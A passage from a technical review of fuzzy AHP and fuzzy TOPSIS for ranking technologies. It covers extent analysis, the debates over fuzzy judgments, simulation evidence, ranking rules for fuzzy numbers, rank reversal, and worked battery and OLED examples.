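Consistency is also harder to check with fuzzy comparisons. Ahmed notes that no consistency measure for them is generally accepted and that most practitioners skip the check. *What Practitioners Really Think About Continuous Software Engineering* (2023), a study of software teams, first converts each triangle to the single number (l + 4m + u) / 6 and then applies Saaty's ratio. This turns (1, 2, 3) into 2 but its reciprocal, (1/3, 1/2, 1), into 0.56 instead of 0.5, so the two entries no longer multiply to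 1, although Saaty's calculation assumes they do.

### How extent analysis loses a criterion

Chang's 1996 extent analysis is the most popular form of fuzzy AHP. It adds up each row corner by corner and divides by the grand total, which gives every criterion a triangular fuzzy number. For the airline, after-sales service gets (0.143, 0.368, 0.833) and references get (0.095, 0.211, 0.5).

Chang then compares the triangles instead of taking centroids. The degree of possibility that one triangle is at least as large as another is 1 if its peak is at least as high. Otherwise it is the height at which the falling side of the lower triangle crosses the rising side of the higher one:

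- degree = (u₂ − l₁) / ((u₂ − m₂) + (m₁ − l₁)), where triangle 1 has the higher peak, or 0 if the triangles do not overlap.

A criterion's score is its smallest degree against any other criterion. The weights are the scores rescaled to add up to 1. For references against after-sales service, the degree is 0.357 / (0.289 + 0.226) = 0.69. The airline's scores are 1 for after-sales service, 0.87 for adequacy, 0.69 for references and 0.45 for know-how, which give weights of 0.332, 0.289, 0.231 and 0.148. The order is again the same, and the top three weights are closer together than under Buckley's method.

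The method can give misleading weights when triangles do not overlap. Suppose one criterion has the triangle (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) and another has (0.2, 0.3, 0.4). By their middle values, the second criterion is half as important as the first. But its highest value, 0.4, is below the first's lowest value, 0.5, so its degree of possibility and its weight are both 0, and the first criterion gets all the weight. Ahmed credits this objection to Wang and colleagues.

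Ordinary answers can give a criterion a weight of zero. The table below assumes two criteria, safety and cost, and triangles that extend 1 to each side of the judgment, a common choice.

| Safety compared with cost | Ordinary AHP | Buckley | Extent analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, (1, 2, 3) | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.64 and 0.36 | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| 3, (2, 3, 4) | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.74 and 0.26 | 1 and 0 |
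| 5, (4, 5, 6) | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 1 and 0 |

If an expert judges safety "moderately more important" than cost, extent analysis gives cost a weight of zero. The planner may then fund the safest technology however expensive it is, although the expert never suggested ignoring the price. This happens because the degree of possibility measures whether a criterion could be the most important one, rather than how important it is, so a criterion that matters a good deal but has no chance of coming first gets no weight.

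Researchers still use the method. *What Practitioners Really Think About Continuous Software Engineering* chooses Chang's version for its "more consistent and accurate results", and *Towards Sustainable DevOps* (2023) gives nearly the same reason. Ahmed's comparisons, made four years earlier, suggest the opposite.

### The dispute over fuzzy judgments

Saaty opposed fuzzy versions of his own method. He and Tran argue, in part, that the judgments are already fuzzy, since an expert who hesitates between 3 and 5 can answer 4. This argument is strong against researchers who turn every 4 into (3, 4, 5), which adds no more information than converting ticks on a linguistic scale. It is weaker when experts supply their own triangular fuzzy numbers, as Kahraman and colleagues recommend.

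Saaty and Tran also object that no theorem shows that fuzzifying judgments makes the weights more valid. They want advocates to state the exact conditions under which the method works. They cite a result from matrix theory that small changes to a nearly consistent table barely move the weights, provided the criteria are few and of similar importance. By this argument, fuzzifying good judgments changes them only slightly and so should barely move the weights, which is roughly what happened in the airline's case.

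The demand for a theorem is somewhat one-sided, because no theorem can show that ordinary AHP gives valid weights when the judgments are poor. Saaty defends the method largely with trials whose answers are known. But it is reasonable to ask people who complicate a working method to show that they have improved it.

Saaty and Tran ran such a test with three exercises. In the first, about 30 people compared how much Americans drink of seven beverages. The second compared the protein in seven foods, and the third compared the areas of five shapes, with very inconsistent judgments. The table shows the total error in the weights for each exercise.

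| Exercise | Ordinary AHP | Fuzzy version |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| Protein | 0.103 | 0.167 |
| Areas | 0.172 | 0.183 and 0.244 (two runs) |

The fuzzy version did worse each time, but it used neither Buckley's method nor Chang's. Saaty and Tran ran a simulation that searched the range around each judgment for more consistent values. For the drinks, this lowered the consistency ratio from 0.022 to 0.017 and more than doubled the error. This is good evidence that adjusting judgments to make them more consistent can make the weights worse. We can infer little from it about methods that leave the middle values unchanged.

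Zhü (2014), in *Fuzzy analytic hierarchy process*, criticised the popular methods as a group, arguing that their definition of fuzzy numbers and their rules for calculating with them contradict both fuzzy set theory and the basic principles of AHP. Zhü added that fuzzy AHP has no generally accepted way to rank fuzzy numbers and no way to check whether its results are valid.

In AHP, if A is twice as important as B, then B is half as important as A, and the two judgments must multiply to 1. Multiplying the fuzzy judgments corner by corner, however, gives (1, 2, 3) × (1/3, 1/2, 1) = (1/3, 1, 3). The usual arithmetic causes this conflict by treating one judgment as two independent ones. If the true ratio is 3, its reciprocal can only be 1/3, and the product is 1 wherever in the triangle the ratio lies. The conflict therefore doesn't discredit the idea of a fuzzy judgment. The same arithmetic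 mistake stretched the weight of after-sales service to 0.821.

Zhü is right that researchers have not agreed on how to rank fuzzy numbers, and extent analysis shows that a bad ranking method can ruin the weights. This disagreement is a reason to choose a method carefully, but it does not make every method wrong. The complaint about validity goes too far, because researchers can test fuzzy AHP on questions with known answers, as they do with ordinary AHP.

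Fedrizzi and Krejčí (2015), in *A note on the paper 'Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process'*, replied that Zhü's evidence and reasoning were very poor and far from proving a fallacy. Chan and colleagues found the reply convincing but still concluded that fuzzy AHP was not preferable to ordinary AHP. One can agree with the reply and still avoid fuzzy AHP, because the weakness of Zhü's argument does not show that the method improves the weights.

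Both versions share a weakness. If an expert prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, the weights should preserve that order. *On the order of the preference intensities in fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2008) proves that this cannot be guaranteed when the fuzzy comparisons are inconsistent. The problem was already known in ordinary AHP, and replacing single numbers with triangular fuzzy numbers does not remove it.

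### How often the triangles change anything

Chan and colleagues measured how far Buckley's weights differ from Saaty's. For tables with two, three or four criteria, they tested every combination of judgments on the scale that passed the consistency rule. For five to nine criteria, they drew between 100,000 and 2 million tables at random. They turned each judgment above the diagonal into a symmetric triangle, so a half-width of 0.5 turns 3 into (2.5, 3, 3.5). Below the diagonal, they used the reciprocals.

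Their measure adds up the differences for all the criteria. The airline's four differences add up to 0.048, which would be just under their 5 percent mark.

| Criteria | Consistent tables | Differ by more than 5% at half-width 0.5 | At half-width 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,105 | 0.2% | 30% |
| 4 | 873,257 | 1.7% | 43% |

The weights therefore change little unless the triangles are very wide. With larger tables, the two methods differ even when the half-width is zero, because Buckley's method uses geometric means and Saaty's uses the eigenvector. Chan and colleagues attribute most of the extra difference in large tables to this rather than to fuzziness.

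They also found that large differences occur when experts judge some criteria equally important, and concluded that fuzzy AHP may be useful in such cases. With three criteria and a half-width of 0.9, all 331 tables above the 5 percent mark contain at least one judgment of 1, and none of the other 774 do.

But their way of building triangles creates this effect. With a half-width of 0.5, "equal" becomes (0.5, 1, 1.5) for the criterion listed first and the reciprocal, (0.67, 1, 2), for the one listed second. The second triangle extends to higher values, so the first criterion gets a weight of 0.475 and the second 0.525, even though the expert considers them equal. At a half-width of 0.9, the weights are 0.34 and 0.66. Swapping the order of the criteria on the questionnaire would swap their weights. A triangle that is its own reciprocal, such as (2/3, 1, 3/2), avoids the problem.

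The listing order can even change which criterion ranks highest. Suppose an expert rates A and B as equal, A as three times as important as C, and B as twice as important as C. Ordinary AHP gives A a weight of 0.44 and B a weight of 0.39. With a half-width of 0.9 and A listed first, the fuzzy weights are 0.36 for A and 0.49 for B.

Chan and colleagues present a similar change in the airline's case as an example of when fuzzy AHP can matter. They changed the comparison between references and adequacy from 1/2 to 1. Ordinary AHP then gave both criteria a weight of 0.232, while the fuzzy version gave 0.215 to references and 0.263 to adequacy. But they changed only the middle value, so the triangle became (1/3, 1, 1), which allows adequacy to be up to three times as important as references but never less important. With (1/3, 1, 3), the two fuzzy weights are also equal.

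To see how often the ranking of criteria changes, they checked 241 tables with three criteria and 59,509 with four. The ranking stayed the same at every half-width up to 0.9 in 72.6 percent of the smaller tables and 65 percent of the larger ones. They also state that fuzzy numbers had no influence on the ranking in more than 90 percent of cases. That figure includes tables whose ranking stays the same only up to some smaller half-width, so it overstates how stable the rankings are under very wide triangles.

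Studies of single decisions have found similar agreement. *A Comparative Study of AHP and Fuzzy AHP Method for Inconsistent Data* (2021) cites an experiment by Vayvay and colleagues in which both methods gave the same results.

### Which weights come closer to the truth

When the two methods differ, only a test against some standard can show which is better. Ahmed began by comparing nine fuzzy algorithms. For each table, a computer drew random weights, calculated the comparisons they imply, disturbed the entries to imitate an inconsistent expert, and turned them into triangular fuzzy numbers. Ahmed varied the number of criteria (3, 7, 11 or 15), the half-width of the fuzzy numbers (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) and the inconsistency (low, medium or high), and used 13 tables for each of the 48 combinations, or 624 in total.

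The score is a compatibility index. It divides each comparison by the ratio of the two calculated weights and averages the results over the whole table. It is 1 if the weights reproduce the comparisons exactly, and higher values mean a worse fit.

| Algorithm | Average index |
|---|---|
| Ahmed's own method, from the inverse of each column's sum | 1.060 |
| Van Laarhoven and Pedrycz, with corrected rescaling | 1.062 |
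| Buckley | 1.067 |
| Van Laarhoven and Pedrycz, original | 1.067 |
| Extent analysis with centroids | 1.108 |
| Extent analysis, original | 1.238 |
| Extent analysis, with Wang's rescaling | 1.307 |

Ahmed calls extent analysis the worst of the popular methods, although in these figures the variant with Wang's rescaling does worse than Chang's original. The first four methods in the table perform almost equally. Using centroids instead of degrees of possibility removes more than half of the excess error of extent analysis, which suggests that most of that error comes from how the method compares triangles.

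Wider triangles made every other method less accurate but improved extent analysis. Its index was 0.33 above that of the corrected van Laarhoven and Pedrycz method at a half-width of 0.25, but only 0.07 above at a half-width of 1. This fits the explanation of the zero weights, because wide triangles are more likely to overlap. Ahmed advises people who insist on extent analysis to use wide triangles, which may mean overstating their experts' vagueness to make the calculation work.

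*Fuzzy Extent Analysis* (Ahmed and Kilic, 2016) compared ways of doing the last step of the method on 600 simulated tables, measuring the error against the weights used to generate the tables. Degrees of possibility gave the largest error. In almost all conditions, it was most accurate to use the middle value of each triangle and ignore its width.

Ahmed then compared three of the better fuzzy methods with ordinary AHP on 2,400 simulated tables. Ordinary AHP scored 1.048 with geometric means and 1.049 with the eigenvector, while the fuzzy methods scored between 1.059 and 1.065. The test favours ordinary AHP because the index measures how well the weights fit the middle values, which are the only values ordinary AHP fits. A fuzzy method could therefore score worse even if its weights were closer to the true ones.

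Two experiments with students avoid this problem because the true answers were known. In one, 164 students compared pictures containing 10 to 90 dots, and in the other, 154 compared bottles weighing 50 to 450 grams. The students answered in words, and Ahmed discarded tables that failed the consistency rule, leaving 146 tables from the first experiment and 123 from the second. The next table shows how far the calculated weights were from the true ones when the half-width was 1.

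| Method | Dots | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AHP, geometric mean | 1.138 | 1.140 |
| Ordinary AHP, eigenvector | 1.142 | 1.140 |
| Fuzzy, constrained optimisation | 1.161 | 1.182 |
| Fuzzy, van Laarhoven and Pedrycz with corrected rescaling | 1.165 | 1.186 |
| Fuzzy, Buckley | 1.164 | 1.199 |

Ordinary AHP was more accurate in both experiments. With a half-width of 0.1, the methods performed alike, as expected when the triangular fuzzy numbers are almost single numbers.

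Ahmed saw some promise for fuzzy AHP in the individual results, because Buckley's method beat ordinary AHP with geometric means for 73 of the 146 students who compared dots. The thesis says this happened in almost half the cases in both experiments, but for the bottles it was only 32 of 123, about a quarter. The journal article *Does fuzzification of pairwise comparisons in analytic hierarchy process add any value?* (Ahmed and Kılıç, 2024) also concludes that ordinary AHP is significantly better in general, though fuzzy AHP may have some benefits that deserve more research.

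These experiments are the most direct evidence on the question, but they tested judgments about dots and bottles, which have true ratios, unlike the importance of safety relative to cost. Ahmed also gave every answer the same half-width, whether the student was certain or guessing. The results are therefore evidence against fuzzifying answers automatically, as most studies do. They don't show whether triangular fuzzy numbers would help if each expert set the width.

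He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, used a similar method with language models in place of human experts. The model had to pick the better of two answers to a question in mathematics, programming or another field, where the researchers already knew which was better. To do so, it compared the criteria in pairs and gave its confidence in each comparison as a number from 0 to 1. Higher confidence made the triangular fuzzy number narrower, so that at a confidence of 0.5, (2, 3, 4) became (2.5, 3, 3.5).

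He and colleagues report that fuzzy AHP always matched or beat ordinary AHP. On 620 pairs of answers, the weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, chose correctly 69.8 percent of the time when it scored each answer out of 10, and 75.4 percent with fuzzy AHP. Most of that gain may come from splitting the judgment into criteria, which ordinary AHP does too. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-35B, did best without either form of AHP, at 87.4 percent.

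Their combined method, which averages the direct score with the AHP score, allows a closer comparison. For gpt-oss-20b, it was right on 76.95 percent of the 620 pairs with ordinary AHP and 77.60 percent with fuzzy AHP. That difference of about four pairs is too small to show that the model's stated confidence improved the weights.

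## Ranking the technologies

Once the criteria have weights, a planner can combine the technologies' ratings into a single ranking, for example with fuzzy TOPSIS. The order also depends on how the analyst multiplies fuzzy numbers and decides which of two is larger, and sometimes on which weak technologies are on the list.

### Fuzzy TOPSIS step by step

Hwang and Yoon published ordinary TOPSIS, which scores options by their distances from an ideal and a worst option, in 1981. Chen-Tung Chen (2000), in *Extensions of the TOPSIS for group decision-making under fuzzy environment*, adapted it for groups whose members answer in words. (The Chen who measured agreement between experts by distance is a different person.)

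Suppose a planner compares three batteries on safety and price. Experts rate safety on Chen's scale from 0 to 10, where "fair" is (3, 5, 7), "good" is (7, 9, 10) and "very good" is (9, 10, 10). They estimate the price in dollars per kilowatt-hour as a triangular fuzzy number. Safety has the weight "high", (0.7, 0.9, 1), and price has the weight "medium high", (0.5, 0.7, 0.9).

| Battery | Safety | Price |
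|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion | Fair, (3, 5, 7) | (80, 100, 125) |
| Sodium-ion | Good, (7, 9, 10) | (100, 125, 200) |
| Solid-state | Very good, (9, 10, 10) | (160, 250, 400) |

Chen's procedure has six steps.

1. Average the experts' ratings and weights corner by corner. The table above already holds the averages.
2. Put the criteria on a common scale from 0 to 1. Where more is better, divide every corner by the highest upper corner in the column, which is 10 for safety. Where less is better, divide the lowest lower corner in the column by each corner. The lowest price is 80, so (l, m, u) becomes (80/u, 80/m, 80/l).
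3. Multiply each result by the weight of its criterion, corner by corner.
4. Measure how far each weighted triangle lies from the ideal, (1, 1, 1), and from the worst value, (0, 0, 0). The distance from the ideal is √(((1 − l)² + (1 − m)² + (1 − u)²) / 3), and the distance from the worst value is √((l² + m² + u²) / 3).
5. Add up each battery's distances over the criteria, which gives D⁺ for the ideal and D⁻ for the worst value.
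6. Calculate the closeness score, D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻), and rank the batteries by it.

For lithium-ion, safety becomes (0.3, 0.5, 0.7) in step 2 and (0.21, 0.45, 0.70) in step 3. That triangle lies 0.582 from the ideal value and 0.496 from the worst.

| Battery | Weighted safety | Weighted price | D⁺ | D⁻ | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium-ion | (0.49, 0.81, 1) | (0.20, 0.45, 0.72) | 0.898 | 1.298 | 0.591 |
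| Solid-state | (0.63, 0.90, 1) | (0.10, 0.22, 0.45) | 0.977 | 1.154 | 0.541 |
| Lithium-ion | (0.21, 0.45, 0.70) | (0.32, 0.56, 0.90) | 1.053 | 1.135 | 0.519 |

If every triangle shrinks to a single number v, its distances from the worst value and the ideal are v and 1 − v, which add up to 1, so the closeness score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by the number of criteria. With only the middle values, the batteries score 0.629, 0.562 and 0.505, and their ranking doesn't change. Ordinary TOPSIS doesn't reduce to a weighted sum, because it squares the gaps on all the criteria before adding them.

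A wider triangle lies further from both the ideal and the worst value, which pulls its score towards 0.5. Planners are unlikely to have chosen this effect. With a single criterion, (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) scores 0.306 and the vaguer (0, 0.3, 0.6) scores 0.343. Vague ratings therefore raise the score of a weak technology and lower that of a strong one. The vaguer triangle also outscores (0.23, 0.33, 0.43), which has a higher centroid but scores only 0.335.

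### Other ways to combine the criteria

Fujita and Smarandache list fuzzy versions of 31 methods for scoring, ranking or sorting options. Fuzzy VIKOR combines an option's total weighted shortfall from the best values with its largest single shortfall, so a serious weakness on one criterion counts against it twice. Fuzzy outranking methods, such as fuzzy ELECTRE and PROMETHEE, compare options in pairs on each criterion and add up the weights of the criteria that favour each option. This limits how far a large lead on one criterion can make up for weaker performance on the others.

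Chen's method turns fuzzy numbers into ordinary ones when it measures the distances. Other methods keep them fuzzy through to the totals, so the analyst needs a rule for ranking the totals. Gardašević-Filipović and Šaletić (2010), in *Multicriteria Optimization in a Fuzzy Environment*, make this point about fuzzy AHP, where fuzzy weights produce a fuzzy total for each option.

### Fuzzy numbers have no single natural order

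Two overlapping triangles can each be larger in some respect, a problem that also affects ordered weighted averages. For example, A = (0.1, 0.6, 0.65) has a higher peak and top corner than B = (0.4, 0.5, 0.6), but its bottom corner is much lower.

| Rule | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid, (l + m + u) / 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | B |
| Integral of means, (l + 2m + u) / 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 | B |
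| Graded mean, (l + 4m + u) / 6 | 0.525 | 0.50 | A |
| Peak, m | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |

The four rules differ only in how much weight they give the peak relative to the midpoint of the two ends. The peak gets a third of the weight in the centroid, half in the integral of means, two thirds in the graded mean and all of it in the last rule. A comes first once the peak's share passes five ninths. The planner has to choose that share by deciding how much attention to pay to unlikely values. A cautious planner might ignore the peak and look at the lower end, where B is far ahead. The ranking rule that Roldán López de Hierro and colleagues use for screening also puts A first.

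Yatsalo, Radaev and colleagues (2024), in *A family of fuzzy multi-criteria sorting models FTOPSIS-Sort*, count several dozen methods for ranking fuzzy numbers. Reviewers usually classify them by whether they defuzzify each number, compare each number with a reference set, or compare the numbers in pairs. These classes don't predict which methods agree. For example, Yuan's pairwise method always gives the same order as the integral of means, a defuzzification method, when the fuzzy numbers are independent.

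With so many methods on offer, Wang and Kerre proposed in 2001 a list of reasonable properties that an ordering should have. Among them are these:

- if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C;
- a number that lies entirely above another ranks at least as high;
- the order of A and B does not depend on which other numbers are in the comparison;
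- adding the same fuzzy number to both A and B leaves their order unchanged;
- so does multiplying both by the same positive fuzzy number.

Any rule that scores each fuzzy number with a fixed formula automatically passes the first and third tests. The last two are harder to pass, and *Fuzzy extensions of PROMETHEE* (Yatsalo, Korobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that commonly used ranking methods violate both. These violations matter because an analyst multiplies every rating by a weight and adds up the results.

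Suppose the planner gives the criterion used to compare A and B the weight "medium", (0.25, 0.5, 0.75). Multiplying corner by corner turns A into (0.025, 0.3, 0.488) and B into (0.1, 0.25, 0.45). The centroids are now 0.271 for A and 0.267 for B, so the order has changed even though the same weight was applied to both.

Corner-by-corner multiplication causes this reversal. It pairs a technology's best rating with the highest possible weight and its worst rating with the lowest. Because the centroid averages the three corners, this pairing raises the score of a wide triangle more than that of a narrow one. With the exact product, whose sides are curved, B stays just ahead, by 0.263 to 0.260.

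### How often the shortcuts change the winner

Most analysts use the shortcut anyway. Yatsalo, Radaev and colleagues call it the generally accepted approach in fuzzy decision analysis. They say it is popular because it is easy to program and because many researchers think exact calculation with vague numbers is unnecessary.

Yatsalo, Korobov and colleagues tested the shortcut on PROMETHEE. For each pair of options and each criterion, this method sets the preference for one option over the other to 0 if its lead is below one threshold and to 1 if its lead is above another. It weights and adds the preferences, and an option's final score is its preference over the others minus theirs over it. The researchers generated 5,000 random problems of each type, some with ratings and weights from a seven-word scale and others with random symmetric triangles. They compared the shortcut with a more exact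 calculation that follows the curved sides and ranks by the integral of means.

| Problem | Different winner, shortcut with centroid | Different order, shortcut with centroid | Different winner, shortcut with integral of means | Different order, shortcut with integral of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 options, words | 6% | 17% | 4% | 11% |
| 4 options, random triangles | 11% | 33% | 9% | 26% |
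| 6 options, words | 7% | 37% | 4% | 26% |
| 6 options, random triangles | 13% | 60% | 9% | 48% |

A planner who wants only the best technology is fairly safe, particularly if the experts answered in words. Funding the top three of six is riskier, because the shortcut with the centroid changed which options took those three places, or their order, in 25 percent of the problems where experts answered in words. Rankings differ more often with more options partly because there are more possible orders (720 for six options, 24 for four) and a single swap counts as a difference. Random problems may also contain more near-ties than a real shortlist with an obvious leader.

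The choice of ranking rule can change the result even when the arithmetic is exact. In 1,000 simulated problems with four options rated in words, the centroid and the integral of means gave different winners in 5.6 percent of cases and different orders in 14.4 percent. Korobov, Radaev and Yatsalo (2022) ran similar simulations on TOPSIS in *How Different Are Fuzzy MCDA Models* and judged the differences significant both for picking a winner and for ranking the whole list.

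When two ranking rules disagree, a planner can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong. But a ranking is clearly wrong if it puts one option below another when the first is at least as good on every criterion. Yatsalo, Korobov and colleagues proved that every fuzzy version of PROMETHEE they built can make this error. One of their examples compares three options on three criteria, and the ratings of the first two options are as follows.

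| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | (2, 8, 9) | (0.75, 1.25, 1.5) | (1, 1, 1.75) |
| Option 2 | (2, 3, 13.75) | (1, 1, 1.5) | (0.75, 1.5, 1.5) |

Option 1 has a higher centroid than option 2 on the first criterion, 6.33 to 6.25, and their centroids are equal on the other two. Fuzzy PROMETHEE still ranks option 2 higher because its rating on the first criterion has a long upper tail, which affects the result when the method subtracts ratings and applies its thresholds.

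The researchers also proved that this cannot happen if, for any two ratings on the same criterion, one is at least as high as the other at both ends of every alpha-cut. Words from an ordinary linguistic scale meet this condition, so the problem cannot arise when a single expert answers in words. It may arise with a panel, because averages of words can fail the condition. On the five-point scale used in earlier sections, one "very high" and one "very low" average to (0.375, 0.5, 0.625), while two answers of "medium" average to (0.25, 0.5, 0.75). The first triangle lies inside the second, so neither is at least as high as the other at both ends.

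### A technology that comes last can change the winner

Rank reversal is a change in the order of two options when someone adds or removes a third. Fuzzy TOPSIS can produce it because step 2 divides each column by its largest value, which may belong to an otherwise poor option.

The effect is clearest with ordinary numbers, which are a limiting case of fuzzy numbers where l = m = u. Suppose technologies A and B are rated on two criteria, each with a weight of 0.5, and higher ratings are better. A has ratings of (8, 5) and B has (5, 8.2), so the column maximums are 8 and 8.2.

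- A scores (0.5 × 8/8 + 0.5 × 5/8.2) / 2 = (0.5 + 0.305) / 2 = 0.402.
- B scores (0.5 × 5/8 + 0.5 × 8.2/8.2) / 2 = (0.3125 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.406.

B wins narrowly. Now a third technology, C, joins the list with (1, 16), which raises the second maximum to 16.

- A scores (0.5 + 0.5 × 5/16) / 2 = (0.5 + 0.156) / 2 = 0.328.
- B scores (0.3125 + 0.5 × 8.2/16) / 2 = (0.3125 + 0.256) / 2 = 0.284.
- C scores (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 × 16/16) / 2 = (0.0625 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.281.

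Adding C moves A ahead of B, even though C comes last and no rating or weight has changed. C nearly doubles the divisor for the second criterion, so each point on that criterion is worth about half as much as before. B's lead there shrinks from 0.195 to 0.1, while A's lead on the first criterion stays at 0.1875.

The battery ranking is just as vulnerable. If someone adds an old type of battery with a price of (20, 30, 40) and a safety rating of "very poor", (0, 0, 1), it comes last with 0.305. But it lowers the reference price from 80 to 20, which shrinks the differences between the other three batteries' price scores, and solid-state moves ahead of sodium-ion by 0.446 to 0.434. A planner could therefore change the recommendation by adding a candidate that has no chance of winning.

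The usual solution is to fix the scale of each criterion before looking at the candidates. If both criteria run from 0 to 20, A and B stay in the same order when other candidates are added, provided that none scores above 20. Fuzzy RAFSI, one of the methods in Fujita and Smarandache's survey, applies the same idea by mapping every criterion onto a single interval.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the scales, and the choice can decide the winner. If both run from 0 to 10, B beats A by 0.330 to 0.325. If the second runs from 0 to 20 because its range is wider, A beats B by 0.263 to 0.228. Choosing a scale is easy for ratings in words, which already have a top value, but hard for the price or performance of a new technology, because the experts are unsure of its limits. If a scale is too short, a later candidate may fall outside it.

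A weight such as 0.5 for price also means little until the experts know what price difference it covers, which could be ten dollars or a thousand. The planner can avoid some of this trouble by first fixing the ends of each scale and then asking, for example, whether a fall in price from 400 to 80 dollars matters more than an improvement in safety from "fair" to "very good". If a new candidate lies outside the scale, the experts have to answer again.

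### Fuzzy at the start, crisp at the end

Criticism of these methods also comes from inside the field. Didier Dubois, who helped found possibility theory, criticised the state of the art in *The role of fuzzy sets in decision sciences* (Dubois, 2011) and questioned practices that decision scientists outside the field find debatable. The objection most relevant to technology ranking is that much fuzzy decision analysis takes an existing crisp method, replaces its numbers with fuzzy ones, and defuzzifies at the end. If the planner sees only one number per technology, it is unclear what purpose the fuzzy numbers serve.

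The objection is strongest when the weights are ordinary numbers and the analyst uses the centroid. The fuzzy arithmetic then changes nothing, as with plain averages of experts' answers, because replacing every rating with its centroid at the start would give the same ranking.

When the weights are also fuzzy, or the method measures distances, the result can differ from the crisp one. The difference is useful only if it reflects something the experts know. In the cases above, it came from multiplying fuzzy numbers corner by corner and from a distance formula that moves vague ratings towards 0.5.

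Researchers who apply these methods mostly give a general reason for using fuzzy versions. *Integrating Fuzzy AHP-TOPSIS for Material Selection in Green Hydrogen and Ammonia Production* (Tamtam and Tourabi, 2025) compares three materials for Morocco's hydrogen industry and ranks a platinum-free catalyst first. Tamtam and Tourabi chose the fuzzy versions because they think ordinary AHP and TOPSIS cannot handle imprecise data. But fuzzy TOPSIS gives each material a single closeness score, which does not show how imprecise the data were.

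In *Fuzzy Sets and Fuzzy Logic in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, an introduction to a journal issue for the fiftieth anniversary of Zadeh's theory, Herrera-Viedma (2015) concedes that fuzzy techniques have attracted "much criticism" since 1965, but replies that the quality of the results has driven the field's growth and that fuzzy tools can represent judgments that are incomplete, subjective or expressed in different formats. The argument about formats has some weight, since triangles let the planner in the battery example treat a criterion given in words and one given in dollars alike. Herrera-Viedma also cites conferences and journals, which show that many researchers use the techniques but not that the techniques rank technologies well.

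A more direct reply is to defuzzify as late as possible and calculate properly until then. Yatsalo, Korobov and colleagues do this, defuzzifying only to compare the final totals. This removes the errors of the shortcut but doesn't answer Dubois's question, because the planner still receives a plain ranking. *A general approach to fuzzy TOPSIS* (2020), by several of the same researchers, also reports a degree of confidence for each technology's rank, so the planner can tell whether first place is secure, which a closeness score alone doesn't show.

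There is little direct evidence on whether fuzzy methods choose well. *Fuzzy Judgments and Fuzzy Sets*, which opposes their use, cites experiments by Buede and Maxwell (1995) as showing that a fuzzy method did the poorest job of finding the right decision. But the sentence it quotes from them is about how often AHP and another established method picked the same option, and agreement with established methods is a weaker test than comparison with a known correct answer.

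### When the ranges would change a decision

A planner who keeps the fuzzy numbers to the end can use them for decisions that a single closeness score cannot support, such as whether a technology stays within a price limit. If a project fails at any price above 200 dollars, sodium-ion is acceptable throughout its range of 100 to 200, but solid-state, at (160, 250, 400), is acceptable only between 160 and 200.

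Adding the weighted triangles gives totals of (0.69, 1.26, 1.72) for sodium-ion and (0.73, 1.12, 1.45) for solid-state. Subtracting each end of the solid-state total from the opposite end of the sodium-ion total puts sodium-ion's lead between −0.76 and 0.99. This range is too wide because the subtraction allows safety to have one weight for sodium-ion and another for solid-state, the same mistake that made the palm oil triangles overlap in the study by Meixner and colleagues. If each criterion has the same weight for both batteries, the lead is between −0.39 and 0.64.

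That range still includes zero, so the experts' answers do not guarantee that sodium-ion is better. With the ratings at their middle values, sodium-ion beats solid-state by at least 0.06 and lithium-ion by at least 0.14 for every pair of weights inside the triangles, so changing the weights alone cannot change the winner. The prices could change it, because solid-state might cost as little as 160 dollars and sodium-ion as much as 200. If the planner can fund only one more piece of work before deciding, a study of manufacturing costs would be more useful than another round of questions about how much safety matters.

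If the triangles had given sodium-ion a lead that was positive across its whole range, every sensible ranking rule would have put it first, and the planner could have funded it at once. If the lead had been mostly negative, the planner might have delayed or funded two small pilots. The closeness scores of 0.591 and 0.541 would look the same in all these cases, so a planner who sees only the scores cannot tell whether to commit the money or find out more.

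## Complete technology studies and whether their results can be checked

Many published studies join several of these steps into one procedure and end with a ranking. Two of them, one on display screens in Taiwan and one on carbon capture in Iran, contain enough detail for a reader to follow the procedure from the panel to the result. Neither group of researchers describes a decision that followed from its ranking, and neither procedure includes a way to check later whether the ranking was right.

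### Display screens in Taiwan

In *A hybrid selection model for emerging technology*, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2010) asked which branches of organic light-emitting diode (OLED) technology Taiwan's display makers should develop. OLED screens emit their own light, so they need no backlight. Kodak, which owned the original patent, had begun to license the technology, and competitors were entering the field.

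1. **Screening.** Six technology experts and five industry analysts rated the importance of 18 criteria in words. The researchers combined the ratings with a min-max rule that put the peak at the average middle value. They dropped the five criteria with a centroid below 0.6.
2. **Additions.** After interviews with experts, they added two criteria, support from technical staff and financial risk.
3. **Weights.** Twelve experts compared the 15 criteria in pairs, and ordinary AHP turned the comparisons into weights.
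4. **Options.** From 2,834 recent American patents, the researchers found 137 older patents that the recent ones cited at least ten times. They grouped those that often appeared together in citations, which gave six fields of technology.
5. **Ranking.** Research managers scored each field on each criterion, and the researchers added up the weighted scores.

| Field | Score |
|---|---|
| Structural design and materials | 4.06 |
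| Control of active-matrix screens (driven by thin-film transistors) | 3.79 |
| Full-colour and multi-colour design | 3.36 |
| Packaging | 2.92 |
| Control of passive-matrix screens (simpler and cheaper) | 2.71 |
| Reduction of heat | 2.58 |

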